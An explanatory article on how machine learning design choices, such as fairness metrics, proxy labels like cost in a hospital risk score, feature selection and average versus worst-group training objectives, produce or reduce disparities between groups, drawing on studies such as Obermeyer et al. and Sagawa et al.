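# How Model Design Choices Produce Bias Between Groups, and Attempts to Design Fairer Models

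## How a model's design can produce bias between groups

A machine learning model is a program that finds patterns in past examples and applies them to new cases. Lenders use such models to judge loan applications, hospitals to choose patients for extra care, and phone makers to turn speech into text. The same model can work well for one group of people and badly for another. Part of the cause is usually the examples, which may include too few people from one group or record decades of unequal treatment. Design choices, meaning decisions about the model or its training rather than about which data to collect, also contribute. Designers choose what the model predicts, which mistakes to penalize in training, and how high a score must be before anyone acts on it. Any of these choices can widen or narrow the gap between groups.

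Bias here means group disparity, a difference between groups in a model's error rates, scores or decisions. Researchers usually define the groups by a protected attribute, such as race, gender or age. The word also has two technical meanings, and much argument comes from confusing them. Statistical bias is systematic error. *Fuck the Algorithm* (Stinson, 2022), a philosophical study, gives the example of a sample with an average height of 210 cm from a population with an average of 170 cm, which is a bias of 40 cm. Inductive bias is the set of assumptions that a learning method brings to the data. For example, a method that fits straight lines assumes that relationships are linear. A method with no assumptions could not generalise, because countless rules fit any finite set of examples.

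Inductive bias and statistical bias are not unfair in themselves, but they can lead to unfairness. If the true relationship between inputs and outcome is curved for a small group and straight for everyone else, a method that assumes a straight line (inductive bias) will consistently err in the same direction for the small group (statistical bias), and its members will receive more wrong decisions (group disparity).

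### One table, several verdicts

Suppose a lender refuses every applicant its model flags as likely to default, and can find out afterwards who would have repaid. The figures below are invented.

| | Group A (400 people) | Group B (200 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Would default, flagged | 60 | 60 |
| Would default, not flagged | 20 | 20 |
| Would repay, flagged | 40 | 15 |
| Would repay, not flagged | 280 | 105 |
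| Base rate | 20% | 40% |
| Selection rate | 25% | 37.5% |
| False positive rate | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| False discovery rate | 40% | 20% |
| Accuracy | 85% | 82.5% |

The four counts at the top form a confusion matrix, which compares the model's predictions with actual outcomes. The base rate is the share of a group that has the predicted outcome, here default, and the selection rate is the share that the model flags. The false positive rate is the share flagged among people who would have repaid, which is 40 of 320 in group A and 15 of 120 in group B. The false discovery rate is the share of flagged people who would have repaid, which is 40 of 100 in group A and 15 of 75 in group B. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy for any group, here 82.5%, compared with 84.2% for all 600 applicants.

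Whether this model is biased depends on the measure used. By false positive rate it is not, because it refuses one in eight creditworthy applicants in each group. By selection rate it is biased against group B, whose members it refuses 1.5 times as often as members of group A. By false discovery rate it is biased against group A, where two in five refusals are mistakes, a higher share than in group B. All three measures correctly describe the same 600 people. Better engineering would not make them agree, since an imperfect model cannot in general equalise all such measures when base rates differ.

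"Unbiased" always means unbiased by some stated measure, for some stated groups. *The Gold in Bias* (Maghool and Ceravolo, 2026) argues more generally that bias is meaningful only relative to goals or references that somebody has chosen. Even a model that passes the chosen test may not be fair. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that equal performance across groups is an unreliable sign of fairness when the data accurately represent an unequal population. For example, if group B defaults more often because lenders have long charged it more, equal false positive rates do not remove that inequality.

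The choice of groups can matter as much as the choice of measure. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023), in *One Model Many Scores*, trained classifiers on US census data to predict whether people on low incomes had public health insurance. They scored each model by the larger of two gaps between racial groups, the gap in false positive rate or the gap in true positive rate (the share of true cases the model identifies). A score of 0 means no gap and 1 means the largest possible gap. They then kept each model fixed and varied the evaluation in 28 ways, with changes such as merging all minorities into one group, comparing every group with every other, leaving out small groups, or testing on a single city. For 94.5% of the models, the score varied by at least 0.9. One fairly ordinary model scored 0.638 under one evaluation and 0 under another. Some of this variation is probably noise, because the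 smallest racial group made up about 0.01% of the records, and a rate computed on a handful of people can easily be 0 or 1. A company could still choose whichever evaluation gave it a good score, which Simson and colleagues call "fairness hacking".

### Where the designers choose

A lender building a model to assess loan applications first chooses a target, which is what the model will predict. The lender wants to know who can repay, but its records hold missed payments and defaults, which may not track ability to repay equally well in every group. A hospital risk score went wrong at this step because it predicted cost instead of illness. The lender then chooses the features, which are the facts about each applicant that the model uses. Leaving out race or gender does little if other features reveal it. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*,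 mention names on a CV and browsing histories as features that reveal gender.

Then the lender needs a loss, also called an objective, which is the quantity that training minimises. Standard training, known as empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average loss over all examples. With 400 applicants from group A and 200 from group B, reducing each person's loss by the same amount lowers the average twice as much for A as for B, so where the groups need different rules, the model ends up closer to A's.

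The k-means clustering algorithm can produce bias between groups even when nothing is wrong with the data. It sorts data points into k clusters by placing k centres to minimise the total distance between the points and their centres. If the data contain a large, spread-out group and a small group some way off, k-means with two clusters can put both centres inside the large group. Ghadiri and colleagues, whose example Stinson uses, gave each group its own centre by making a simple change to the objective.

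A neural network's architecture, meaning the arrangement of its layers and operations before training, affects which patterns the model learns easily. If a lender wants the model to read applicants' letters, it also needs a tokenizer, which splits text into the units a language model reads. A tokenizer may split text in one language into many more units than equivalent text in another. To reduce the computing power the model needs, engineers may compress it, for instance by pruning, which removes weights or layers from the trained network. Compression can harm the model's performance more for some groups than for others.

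By this time the lender may well have several models with about the same accuracy and must choose one. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025) illustrates this with a hiring model in which two decision boundaries, the lines that separate "accept" from "reject", have equal overall accuracy but treat the two groups of applicants differently. Finally, the lender sets the decision threshold. It can refuse everyone whose risk score exceeds 0.5, or only the riskiest tenth of applicants, and this choice changes who gets a loan even though the model is the same.

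Simson and colleagues tested how much such choices matter by varying nine of them in their insurance classifier, including the features, the handling of age and income, the type of model and the cutoff. They ran all 61,440 combinations. The gap score ranged over the whole scale from 0 to 1 and was only weakly related to performance (its correlation with accuracy was 0.19). Most combinations performed about equally well but differed widely in their gaps.

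A low gap is not always a good result, because a model that gives everyone the same answer scores 0. How the records were split between training and testing accounted for 37.5% of the variation in the score, the cutoff for 8.1%, and the interaction between the two for 31.3%. The type of model, taken alone, was not among the ten largest factors. Few engineers would think of the split as a decision about fairness. The split also determines who is in the test set, so part of its effect may be on the measurement rather than the model.

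### Is bias "a data problem"?

Many researchers would blame the training data rather than the model's design. The question was argued publicly in June 2020, after researchers at Duke University released PULSE, a system that turns a blurred picture of a face into a sharp one. When someone gave it a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama, it produced a white man's face. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, wrote on Twitter that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". The system had learned from mostly white faces, LeCun wrote, and the same system trained on a dataset from Senegal would make everyone look African. Synced's *Yann LeCun Quits Twitter Amid Acrimonious Exchanges on AI Bias* (2020) records the reply of Timnit Gebru, technical co-lead of Google's Ethical AI team: "You can't just reduce harms caused by ML to dataset bias."

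If LeCun's prediction is right, PULSE's design also contributes to the bias, because it pulls every face towards whichever group is the majority in the training data. The data determine which group that is, but a method that reproduced the proportions in its training set would not make *everyone* look white, or African.

The exchange, collected by The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, shows that LeCun's considered position was milder than the first tweet. LeCun listed five causes of societal bias: the data, the features, the architecture, the objective and the way people deploy the system. He argued that data is now the main source because modern networks learn features from raw input, whereas engineers used to design features by hand and put their own assumptions into them. He added that choosing one standard type of network over another does not bias a system towards people of a certain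 type. The small effect of model type in Simson and colleagues' experiment fits that last claim, at least for simple classifiers on census records. However, their cutoff result does not fit his broader claim that data is the main source of bias.

El Mahdi El Mhamdi's counter-argument was that a system trained on the entire American population would make almost everyone look white under an L2 loss, which punishes squared error, while an L1 loss, which punishes absolute error, might let more people look Black. No experiment supported this claim, and the two losses may have the opposite effects. Suppose a model must give the same number to three people whose true values are 0, 0 and 10. Squared error is smallest at the mean, 3.3, and absolute error at the median, 0, so the L2 loss gives a prediction closer to the third person's value. The example still shows that changing the loss can change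 a model's predictions when the data stay the same. Alex Rubinsteyn noted more simply that LeCun's preferred remedy, equalising how often each category appears during training, is also an algorithmic choice.

The quarrel was partly about the meaning of "bias". Zajko (2020), in *Conservative AI and social inequality*, observes that the participants had very different implicit understandings of the word. LeCun was explaining why one model made one kind of error, while Gebru was talking about harm. She had complained in a talk that people take away only "diversify our datasets" and ignore social and structural problems.

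The best case for putting data first predates the quarrel. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split each group's expected error into noise (N), statistical bias (B) and variance (V). Noise is the error that no model could avoid with the features available. Statistical bias is the error of the model's typical prediction relative to the best possible one. Variance comes from the accident of which examples landed in the training set. For groups 0 and 1 the gap is then

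|(N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)|

More examples from a badly served group reduce its variance, and more informative features reduce its noise. If the noise differs between groups, no model can close the gap without new information unless it does worse for at least one group than the best possible model would, which is hard to defend in a hospital. Chen and colleagues found that accuracy in predicting the deaths of cancer patients varied by as much as 20% between groups, and that collecting more data often narrows gaps without reducing accuracy. The bias term, B, depends on the choice of model, so even this analysis has to account for design. It also leaves out faulty labels.

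Ceccon and colleagues damaged the training data of seven datasets in controlled ways and kept the test data clean. In some runs they removed members of the disadvantaged group, up to all of them. In others they changed that group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones, or strengthened proxies, which are features that correlate with the protected attribute. Removing people did less harm than is usually assumed, while bad labels combined with proxies could do far more. Fixing the data is therefore good advice, but adding people from the missing group may be the wrong fix. The designer also has to decide which label to trust, which is part of choosing what the model should predict.

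A year after the Twitter argument, Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google Brain, gave the fullest answer to the data view in *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"* (2021). Hooker accepts that most real data are imbalanced, but argues that to rebalance them, designers must know in advance which attributes matter and have labels for those attributes and all their proxies. They seldom do for large collections of images or text. The model's design then affects how much the remaining imbalance matters. For example, networks tend to learn rare and difficult features late in training, so stopping early to save time mainly reduces accuracy for people whose features are rare. Hooker cites similar results for compression and for privacy techniques that clip and blur what the model learns from each example. These cases show that design can amplify a gap that begins with imbalanced data,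 not that it can create one from nothing, though k-means comes close to doing so.

How much harm a shortage of data does depends on the model's design. A very flexible model trained on few examples from group B will have high variance for B, while a rigid one may have high statistical bias for B, and the two problems need different remedies. In *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) consider an image generator that should show women in each profession as often as US labour statistics report them. Setting women's share of the training pictures to that figure is not enough, and they know of no training method that would achieve this. They also cite work by Hall and colleagues, which found that how much an image classifier exaggerated an imbalance varied with its capacity, roughly how complicated a pattern it can learn.

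### Before, during and after training

Designers who want to narrow a gap can step in at three points.

- Before training, they can change the data. Reweighing, for instance, gives training examples different weights so that group and label are no longer associated.
- During training, they can change the objective, by adding a penalty for the gap or by adversarial debiasing, which trains the model so that a second network cannot recover the group from its internal features.
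- After training, they can leave the model alone and adjust its outputs, for example with a different decision threshold for each group.

In a 2023 paper reprinted in Black and Stoyanovich's course reader *Responsibility in the Data Science Lifecycle*, Black, Naidu and colleagues complain that teams often apply one of these fixes without finding out what caused the gap. They discuss Upstart, an American lender whose model used applicants' education details, such as the name of their college. In 2020 Upstart, the civil rights organisation NAACP and the law firm Relman Colfax agreed to an investigation, which found a legally relevant difference in selection rates between Black and white applicants.

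The investigators then looked for an equally good model with a smaller gap. They ruled out the standard fairness techniques, apparently because many of these use race to shape the model's behaviour, which could itself break the law. Using race only to compare finished models seemed safer, so they trained models on one combination of features after another and measured the gap for each. They found a less discriminatory model that performed somewhat worse, but the search took so long that Upstart had already updated the model they were investigating. Black and her co-authors think a search that also covered the other design choices might have found a less discriminatory model sooner.

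## A hospital risk score that predicted cost instead of illness

Many American health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complicated needs more attention from dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to predict who will need the most care in the coming year. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States annually. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, examined one of the largest of these tools and found that it understated how ill Black patients were.

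The bias arose because the tool was trained to predict patients' medical costs, when its designers wanted to know who would be ill. Cost served as a proxy label, a recorded quantity that a model predicts in place of the one its designers care about. Every proxy contains some error. Random error mostly cancels out, but systematic error gives the model label bias, for instance when one group's medical bills are low relative to how ill its members are.

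### Equal scores, unequal health

Through a large academic hospital, Obermeyer and colleagues could see the tool's inputs, its predictions, the label it was trained on and what later happened to the patients. Outsiders rarely get this much access to commercial software. They studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients, all insured, between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for the programme, and it asked primary care doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th. The tool's inputs came from the previous year's insurance claims and included age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race.

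Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, so the score did not track need equally well for both groups. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, while white patients had 3.8. At equal scores, Black patients' systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Based on earlier clinical research, an HbA1c difference of that size implies a 30% difference in death rates.

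Obermeyer and colleagues estimated how many places this affected by simulating a score without the gap. They replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the Black and white patients at the cutoff were equally ill. With the cutoff at the 97th percentile, the share of selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The 46.5% figure shows how large the gap in health was, but a model that ranked everyone by predicted illness would probably select a smaller share of Black patients. The swaps behind the figure relied on how many illnesses patients turned out to have, which no model knows in advance. They also brought in only Black patients, although some white patients below the cutoff were presumably sicker than some above it.

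### Why an audit against cost would have passed the model

Care for Black patients at the hospital cost $1,801 less per year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Even patients with insurance can struggle to get to a doctor because of jobs, childcare and transport. Obermeyer and colleagues also point to discrimination and distrust, and cite a trial in which Black patients accepted more preventive care when researchers randomly assigned them a Black doctor. Black patients made nearly twice as many emergency visits per year as white patients (0.35 against 0.19) but fewer outpatient visits (4.31 against 4.94).

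The score was well calibrated for cost, meaning that the same score went with roughly the same spending in both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, they cost $35,541 and $34,059 respectively. An auditor who compared the tool's predictions with actual costs would therefore have seen little wrong. Checking selection rates would have been even more misleading, because Black patients accounted for 11.9% of the records but 17.7% of the automatic selections, so the tool would have seemed to favour them.

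A model can be perfectly accurate and still unfair in this way. Suppose two groups of 100 people are equally ill, but each illness leads to $3,000 of spending in group A and only $2,100 in group B, whose members find it harder to see a doctor. The programme has 40 places.

| Illnesses per person | People in each group | Cost per person, group A | Cost per person, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | $18,000 | $12,600 |
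| 5 | 10 | $15,000 | $10,500 |
| 4 | 10 | $12,000 | $8,400 |
| 1 | 70 | $3,000 | $2,100 |

A model that predicts cost perfectly gives 30 places to group A and 10 to group B. People in A with four illnesses get in because they cost $12,000 each, while people in B with five illnesses are left out because they cost $10,500. Ranking people by number of illnesses instead gives each group 20 places.

The first model picks exactly the 40 most expensive people, so its false positive rate and false discovery rate, measured against cost, are zero in both groups. But the people it selects from B have six illnesses each, while those it selects from A average five, a difference similar to the one at the hospital's cutoff.

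In *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm that Guides Health Decisions for Millions*, a talk about the study, Obermeyer traces the problem to the algorithm's objective function and calls it a "problem formulation error". The problem could occur even with accurate cost records, and adding Black patients to the training set would only have made the forecasts of their spending more precise.

### Changing the label

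Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the hospital's data, without race, and varied only the label, which is the outcome a model is trained to predict. The first predicted total cost, the second predicted avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

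| Label | Black share of the group | Its share of all costs | Its share of avoidable costs | Its share of active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

The Black share nearly doubles from the top row to the bottom row. Obermeyer and colleagues describe the models' predictive performance as notably similar, which slightly overstates the similarity. The illness model's group accounts for 41% more of the chronic conditions than the cost model's group but 27% less of the spending, a noticeable loss for a health system that only wanted to find expensive patients.

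Predicting cost made some sense, because the programmes are partly meant to save money. The Society of Actuaries also evaluated ten widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost. But the programmes save money mainly by preventing the sudden deteriorations that put people in hospital, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. Total cost is therefore a poor label even for a manager who cares about the budget, and avoidable cost would be a better one.

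The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data from 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. Working with the researchers, the company kept the same inputs and training process but replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. This is the strongest evidence for replacing the label, because the test used the commercial system's own data and changed nothing else. The test did not measure what happened to patients afterwards.

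Human review had done little to correct the original score. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled in the hospital's programme. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores, at the same enrolment rates, would have made that share 18.3%, and the difference was not statistically significant in the study's test. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have raised the share to 26.9%.

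### When an extra feature makes the model worse

A designer who has only a proxy label can still choose the features. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) prove in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* that the usual advice to include every available feature can fail under label bias. That advice assumes that useful information improves the predictions and that the model will ignore the rest.

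Let Y be the true outcome and Y′ the proxy. X stands for the features already in the model and Z for the one the designer might add. A simple model predicts the proxy from X alone, S = E[Y′ | X], and a complex model uses both, C = E[Y′ | X, Z]. Their theorem gives the difference between the two models' mean squared errors on the *true* outcome:

E[(C − Y)²] − E[(S − Y)²] = E[Var(Y′ | X)] − E[Var(Y′ | X, Z)] − 2E[Cov(C, Y | X)]

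A positive result means that adding Z made the model worse. The difference between the two variance terms measures how much Z helps to predict the proxy, and it is never negative. The covariance term measures whether, among people with the same X, the complex model's predictions rise and fall with the truth. If the covariance is zero or negative, and the two models' predictions differ at all, the complex model is worse. If it is positive, the complex model is better only when twice the covariance exceeds the variance that Z explains, so a feature that greatly improves predictions of the proxy needs a larger covariance.

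The corollary turns this into a rule for a single feature that enters the model linearly. The designer should leave Z out if, among people with the same X, it is unrelated to the true outcome or related to the truth and the proxy in opposite directions:

E[Cov(Y, Z | X)] = 0, or sign E[Cov(Y, Z | X)] = −sign E[Cov(Y′, Z | X)]

If the proxy is just the truth plus independent noise, the usual advice holds and more information generally helps.

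Zanger-Tishler and colleagues illustrate the rule with criminal risk scores. Judges want to know whether a defendant is likely to commit another crime, but the records show arrests, which also depend on where the police are. Suppose, using invented numbers, that police make an arrest for half of all offences in one district and a fifth in another. One person from each district was arrested twice last year, which suggests about four offences by the person in the heavily policed district and ten by the other. Past behaviour is an imperfect guide, so suppose each person's offending moves halfway towards an average of six. Next year the first person commits five offences and the second eight, with expected arrests of 2.5 and 1.6.

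A model that uses the district will correctly predict more arrests for the first person, but a judge who reads its score as the risk of committing a crime will rank the two people in the wrong order. A model that uses only the arrest records will give them the same score, which is a smaller error.

The example assumes that the district has no effect on behaviour. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues examined how much this assumption matters, using records of 25,918 felony arrests in a large US county from 2013 to 2019. Their simple model predicted rearrest from age and past arrests, and their complex model also considered whether the arrest was in a heavily policed area. Because nobody can observe every crime, they simulated future offending under different assumptions about how it was related to area among people of the same age and arrest record. The simple model was better at ranking offenders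 above non-offenders when people from heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend, while the complex model was better when they were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. A designer cannot tell from the arrest data which assumption is true, and so needs a theory of how the arrests came about.

Medicine offers a better test, because hospital records contain a more direct measure of need. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used a synthetic version of the hospital study's data, which Obermeyer and colleagues had released to protect patients' privacy. They trained two models to predict future cost. The complex model used 150 predictors, including demographics and past spending, and the simple one used only the 128 that described current health. For every programme size they tried, choosing patients with the simple model enrolled more Black patients and more patients who went on to have at least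 three chronic diseases.

So even a designer who had to use the cost label could have done better by removing features. The comparison favors the simple model somewhat more than it appears to, for two reasons. First, the complex model included race, which the commercial tool did not, so it could learn directly that Black patients cost less at the same level of illness. Second, the test counted recorded diseases, and much of the simple model's input was records of current disease.

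### Illness is a proxy too

The count of chronic conditions has a similar weakness to cost, because it includes only conditions that a doctor has diagnosed. Someone who rarely sees a doctor may have diabetes without a record of it. The Black patients in the hospital study had fewer outpatient visits, where such conditions are usually diagnosed.

In the invented example, suppose doctors miss one illness in every member of group B who has more than one. People in B with six illnesses appear to have five, and those with five appear to have four. Ranking by recorded illnesses, with ties split evenly, gives B 15 of the 40 places, more than the 10 it got under the cost label but fewer than the 20 it should have.

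If Black patients' illnesses go unrecorded more often, the true gap in health at equal scores is larger than the one Obermeyer and colleagues measured, so missing diagnoses would not overturn their main finding. The laboratory results also depend less on a doctor's judgement than diagnoses do, although a patient still has to come in for the test. Missing diagnoses do threaten the remedy, because a model trained on recorded illness would keep part of the old bias. An audit that used the same records as its standard would miss that part, for the same reason that an audit against cost missed the original bias.

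Illness may also be the wrong target. A programme with limited places should presumably take the people it would help most, who may not be the sickest. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that identifying these people is a causal question, which health systems avoid by assuming that patients with the greatest need will benefit most. Answering it would require comparing how similar patients fare with and without the programme, for example in a randomised trial.

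Outside medicine, the true outcome can be even harder to measure. Unreported crimes leave no record, and in welfare investigations the label may be a caseworker's subjective judgement. Other data sometimes give a better estimate. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite research that used mobile phone movements to estimate actual speeding, and found that the number of speeding tickets varied between neighbourhoods even after accounting for actual speeding. They suggest that designers who cannot measure the true outcome for everyone should measure it for a small sample. The sample may be too small to train a model, but designers can use it to check which features help.

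### Methods for choosing or modelling a label

Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, propose AEquity, a method for comparing candidate labels before training the full model. It takes the patients that a label marks as high-risk and separates them by race. It then trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses each record and then reconstructs it, on samples of increasing size. AEquity uses how quickly the reconstruction error falls to estimate how many records the network needs to learn each group. If the estimates differ a lot, the label is probably picking out different kinds of patients in the two groups.

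Gulamali and colleagues tried AEquity on 1,024 patients from the hospital dataset, half of them Black. When total cost defined high risk, AEquity's estimates of how many records it needed for Black and white patients differed by 0.47 on a base-2 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 1.4. The difference was indistinguishable from zero when chronic conditions defined high risk instead. Among low-risk patients, the difference was significant with every label, but smaller with chronic conditions than with either cost label.

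This result agrees with the original study and needed only 3% of the data, but AEquity was tested on a case where the answer was already known. It also uses only what is in the records, so it cannot detect an illness that doctors missed. A good label could fail the test if two groups really have different patterns of disease. If no candidate label passes, someone has to create a better one, which Gulamali and colleagues say can be slow and costly.

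Another approach is to stop looking for one good label. A Bayesian measurement model treats need as a hidden quantity and treats costs, diagnoses and laboratory results as imperfect readings of it. In a simple version, reading j for patient i in group g is

reading = aⱼ₉ + bⱼ × needᵢ + noise

where the subscripts on a stand for the reading and the group. The term a can differ between groups, so the model can allow for lower spending by Black patients at the same level of need. It combines the readings with prior assumptions and returns a range of plausible values for each patient's need, which is more honest than a single number when the readings conflict.

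The data alone cannot determine the group terms. If every member of group B were sicker than the model supposed, and every reading understated their illness by a matching amount, the records would look the same. The designer therefore has to assume that at least one reading, perhaps a blood test, works equally well in both groups, or put equivalent information into the prior assumptions. A designer who simply picks a label also makes an assumption, perhaps without noticing, but a measurement model makes it explicit so that a doctor can dispute it.

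### Since the study

In written testimony to a US Senate committee, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, Obermeyer (2024) argued that AI could change medicine and health care for better or worse, depending on how people build and apply it. The health policy organisation KFF invited him to discuss how much the industry had progressed since his study on a June 2026 podcast, *Is AI (Still) Biased?* (2026).

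In *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care AI*, published that November, Runquist (2026) gives a less reassuring account of the industry's progress. Runquist argues that health care is adopting AI faster than it is building the oversight needed to detect unequal effects, while federal requirements are narrowing. Runquist wants health system leaders to demand transparency from vendors, and provides sample contract clauses and a checklist to use before buying a tool. For a risk score, the vendor should have to disclose the training label, because accuracy figures broken down by race can look fine even when the label is wrong. Runquist also warns that the evidence is most extensive on bias against Black patients and has gaps for other groups.

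## Training for the average or for the worst-off group: the hair-colour classifier

The hospital score failed Black patients because its designers chose the wrong label. A model can also fail a group when every label is correct, because standard training minimises the average error, and a small group has little effect on that average. The usual test case is CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labelled for hair colour and gender. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained a network to tell blond hair from dark. It classified 94.8% of new photographs correctly, but only 41.1% of those showing blond men.

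Blond men are rare in the data. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) gives these counts for the 162,770 training photographs.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Blond | 22,880 | 1,387 |
| Not blond | 71,629 | 66,874 |

About 24% of the women but only 2% of the men are blond. Gender is therefore a spurious feature, meaning it helps predict the label in the training data but has nothing to do with what the label means. A network that labelled every man dark-haired would classify about 98% of the men correctly, and misclassifying the blond men would lower its overall accuracy by less than one percentage point.

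Networks take similar shortcuts in medicine, where errors matter more than in classifying a celebrity's hair colour. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, mention pneumonia-detection networks that relied on metal tokens in the X-rays, which differed between hospitals, instead of signs of the disease.

### Minimising the average or the largest loss

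Let θ stand for the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and ℓ for the loss on one photograph, which is high when the network is confident and wrong. Standard training (ERM) minimises the average of ℓ over all n photographs:

minimise over θ: (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is a photograph and yᵢ its label. If 95% of the photographs come from group A and 5% from group B, this average equals 0.95 × L(A) + 0.05 × L(B), where L(A) and L(B) are the average losses within each group. Suppose training could produce either of two models, with these invented losses.

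| | Loss in A | Loss in B | Average loss | Largest group loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.10 | 2.00 | 0.195 | 2.00 |
| Model 2 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.205 | 0.30 |

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) selects model 1, although group B's loss is almost seven times as high as it would be under model 2. When A makes up 95% of the data and B makes up 5%, a 0.01 reduction in A's loss outweighs any increase in B's loss smaller than 0.19.

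Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the last column instead:

minimise over θ: max over groups g of L(g)

It picks model 2. "Distributionally" refers to the mix of groups a model may be used on after training. A model's average loss can't exceed its largest group loss, whatever the mix of A and B, so model 2's average stays at or below 0.30 even if everyone it is used on belongs to B. For CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues used the four combinations of hair colour and gender as their groups. The network needs these group labels only during training.

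To find such a model, group DRO gives each group a weight q(g), with the weights adding up to 1, and repeats four steps:

1. Draw a group at random, with equal chances, then draw a photograph from that group and compute the loss ℓ.
2. Multiply the group's weight by exp(η × ℓ), where η is a small step size.
3. Rescale all the weights so that they again add up to 1.
4. Adjust the network to reduce the loss on that photograph, in proportion to the group's weight: θ ← θ − α × q(g) × ∇ℓ, where α is another step size and ∇ℓ is the direction in which the loss rises fastest.

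The second step multiplies the weights, so a group whose loss stays high gains weight exponentially. Suppose A and B start with weights of 0.5, η is 0.1, and their losses stay at 0.2 and 2.0. After ten draws from each group, B's weight would be 0.86. In practice, B's loss falls as its weight grows, and the gap between the weights stops growing once the losses are equal.

Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier version of the algorithm, which trained at each step on the group with the worst average loss, was unstable. They proved that their gradual version converges when the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate dips where training could get stuck). Neural network losses are not convex, so the evidence for CelebA has to come from experiments.

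### When a network fits every photograph

With the usual training settings, group DRO made no difference on CelebA. Worst-group accuracy was 41.1% under both objectives. The network, a standard design called ResNet-50, is large enough to fit the whole training set, and under both objectives it classified at least 99.9% of the training photographs correctly even in its worst group. When the loss on every photograph is close to zero, the average loss and the largest group loss are both close to zero, so group DRO has almost nothing left to reduce. The network had in effect memorised the 1,387 blond men, which did not help it recognise new ones.

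Sagawa and colleagues therefore used regularisation, which makes it harder for the network to fit all the training data. They either penalised large weights a thousand times more heavily than usual (a strong L2 penalty) or stopped training after one pass through the data instead of 50. The table shows accuracy on new photographs.

| Regularisation | Objective | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
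|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | ERM | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| Weak | Group DRO | 94.7% | 41.1% |
| Strong L2 penalty | ERM | 95.8% | 37.8% |
| Strong L2 penalty | Group DRO | 93.5% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | ERM | 94.6% | 25.0% |
| Early stopping | Group DRO | 91.8% | 88.3% |

When a strong penalty stops the network from fitting every photograph, the training objective determines which ones it gets wrong. Under this penalty, ERM got only 40.4% of the worst group's training photographs right, while group DRO got 93.4%. With weak regularisation, group DRO failed less completely on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures that Sagawa and colleagues made by pasting water birds and land birds onto backgrounds of water or land. It raised worst-group accuracy on that set from 60.0% to 76.9% even with the usual settings, and reached 84.6% with a strong penalty.

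The early-stopping results partly support Hooker's warning that stopping early mainly harms people whose features are rare. Under ERM, stopping early cut worst-group accuracy from 41.1% to 25.0%. Under group DRO, it more than doubled worst-group accuracy, so stopping early can hurt or help a small group depending on the training objective.

On 100,000 new photographs with the same mix of groups as the training set, switching from ERM to group DRO under the strong penalty would correct at least 400 mistakes about blond men but add about 2,700 about everyone else. Anyone who counts all mistakes equally should prefer ERM. The argument for group DRO is that a model that is wrong about most members of one group is worse than one that makes more mistakes but spreads them more evenly.

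The method also requires someone to define the groups in advance, though the definitions need not be exactly right. Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant traits, such as smiling, which made 64 groups. Accuracy on the worst-off of the original four groups was still 78.9%.

### Balancing the groups

An engineer could also fix the weights in advance so that each group counts equally, much as reweighing does for tables of records. On CelebA this worked nearly as well as group DRO. After a wider search for good settings, Sagawa and colleagues got worst-group accuracies of 47.8% with ERM, 83.3% with fixed weights and 88.9% with group DRO. But on MultiNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither, fixed weights did slightly worse than ERM (64.8% against 66.4%), while group DRO reached 77.7%. Fixed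 weights depend only on how rare a group is, and a rare group may be easier to learn than a common one.

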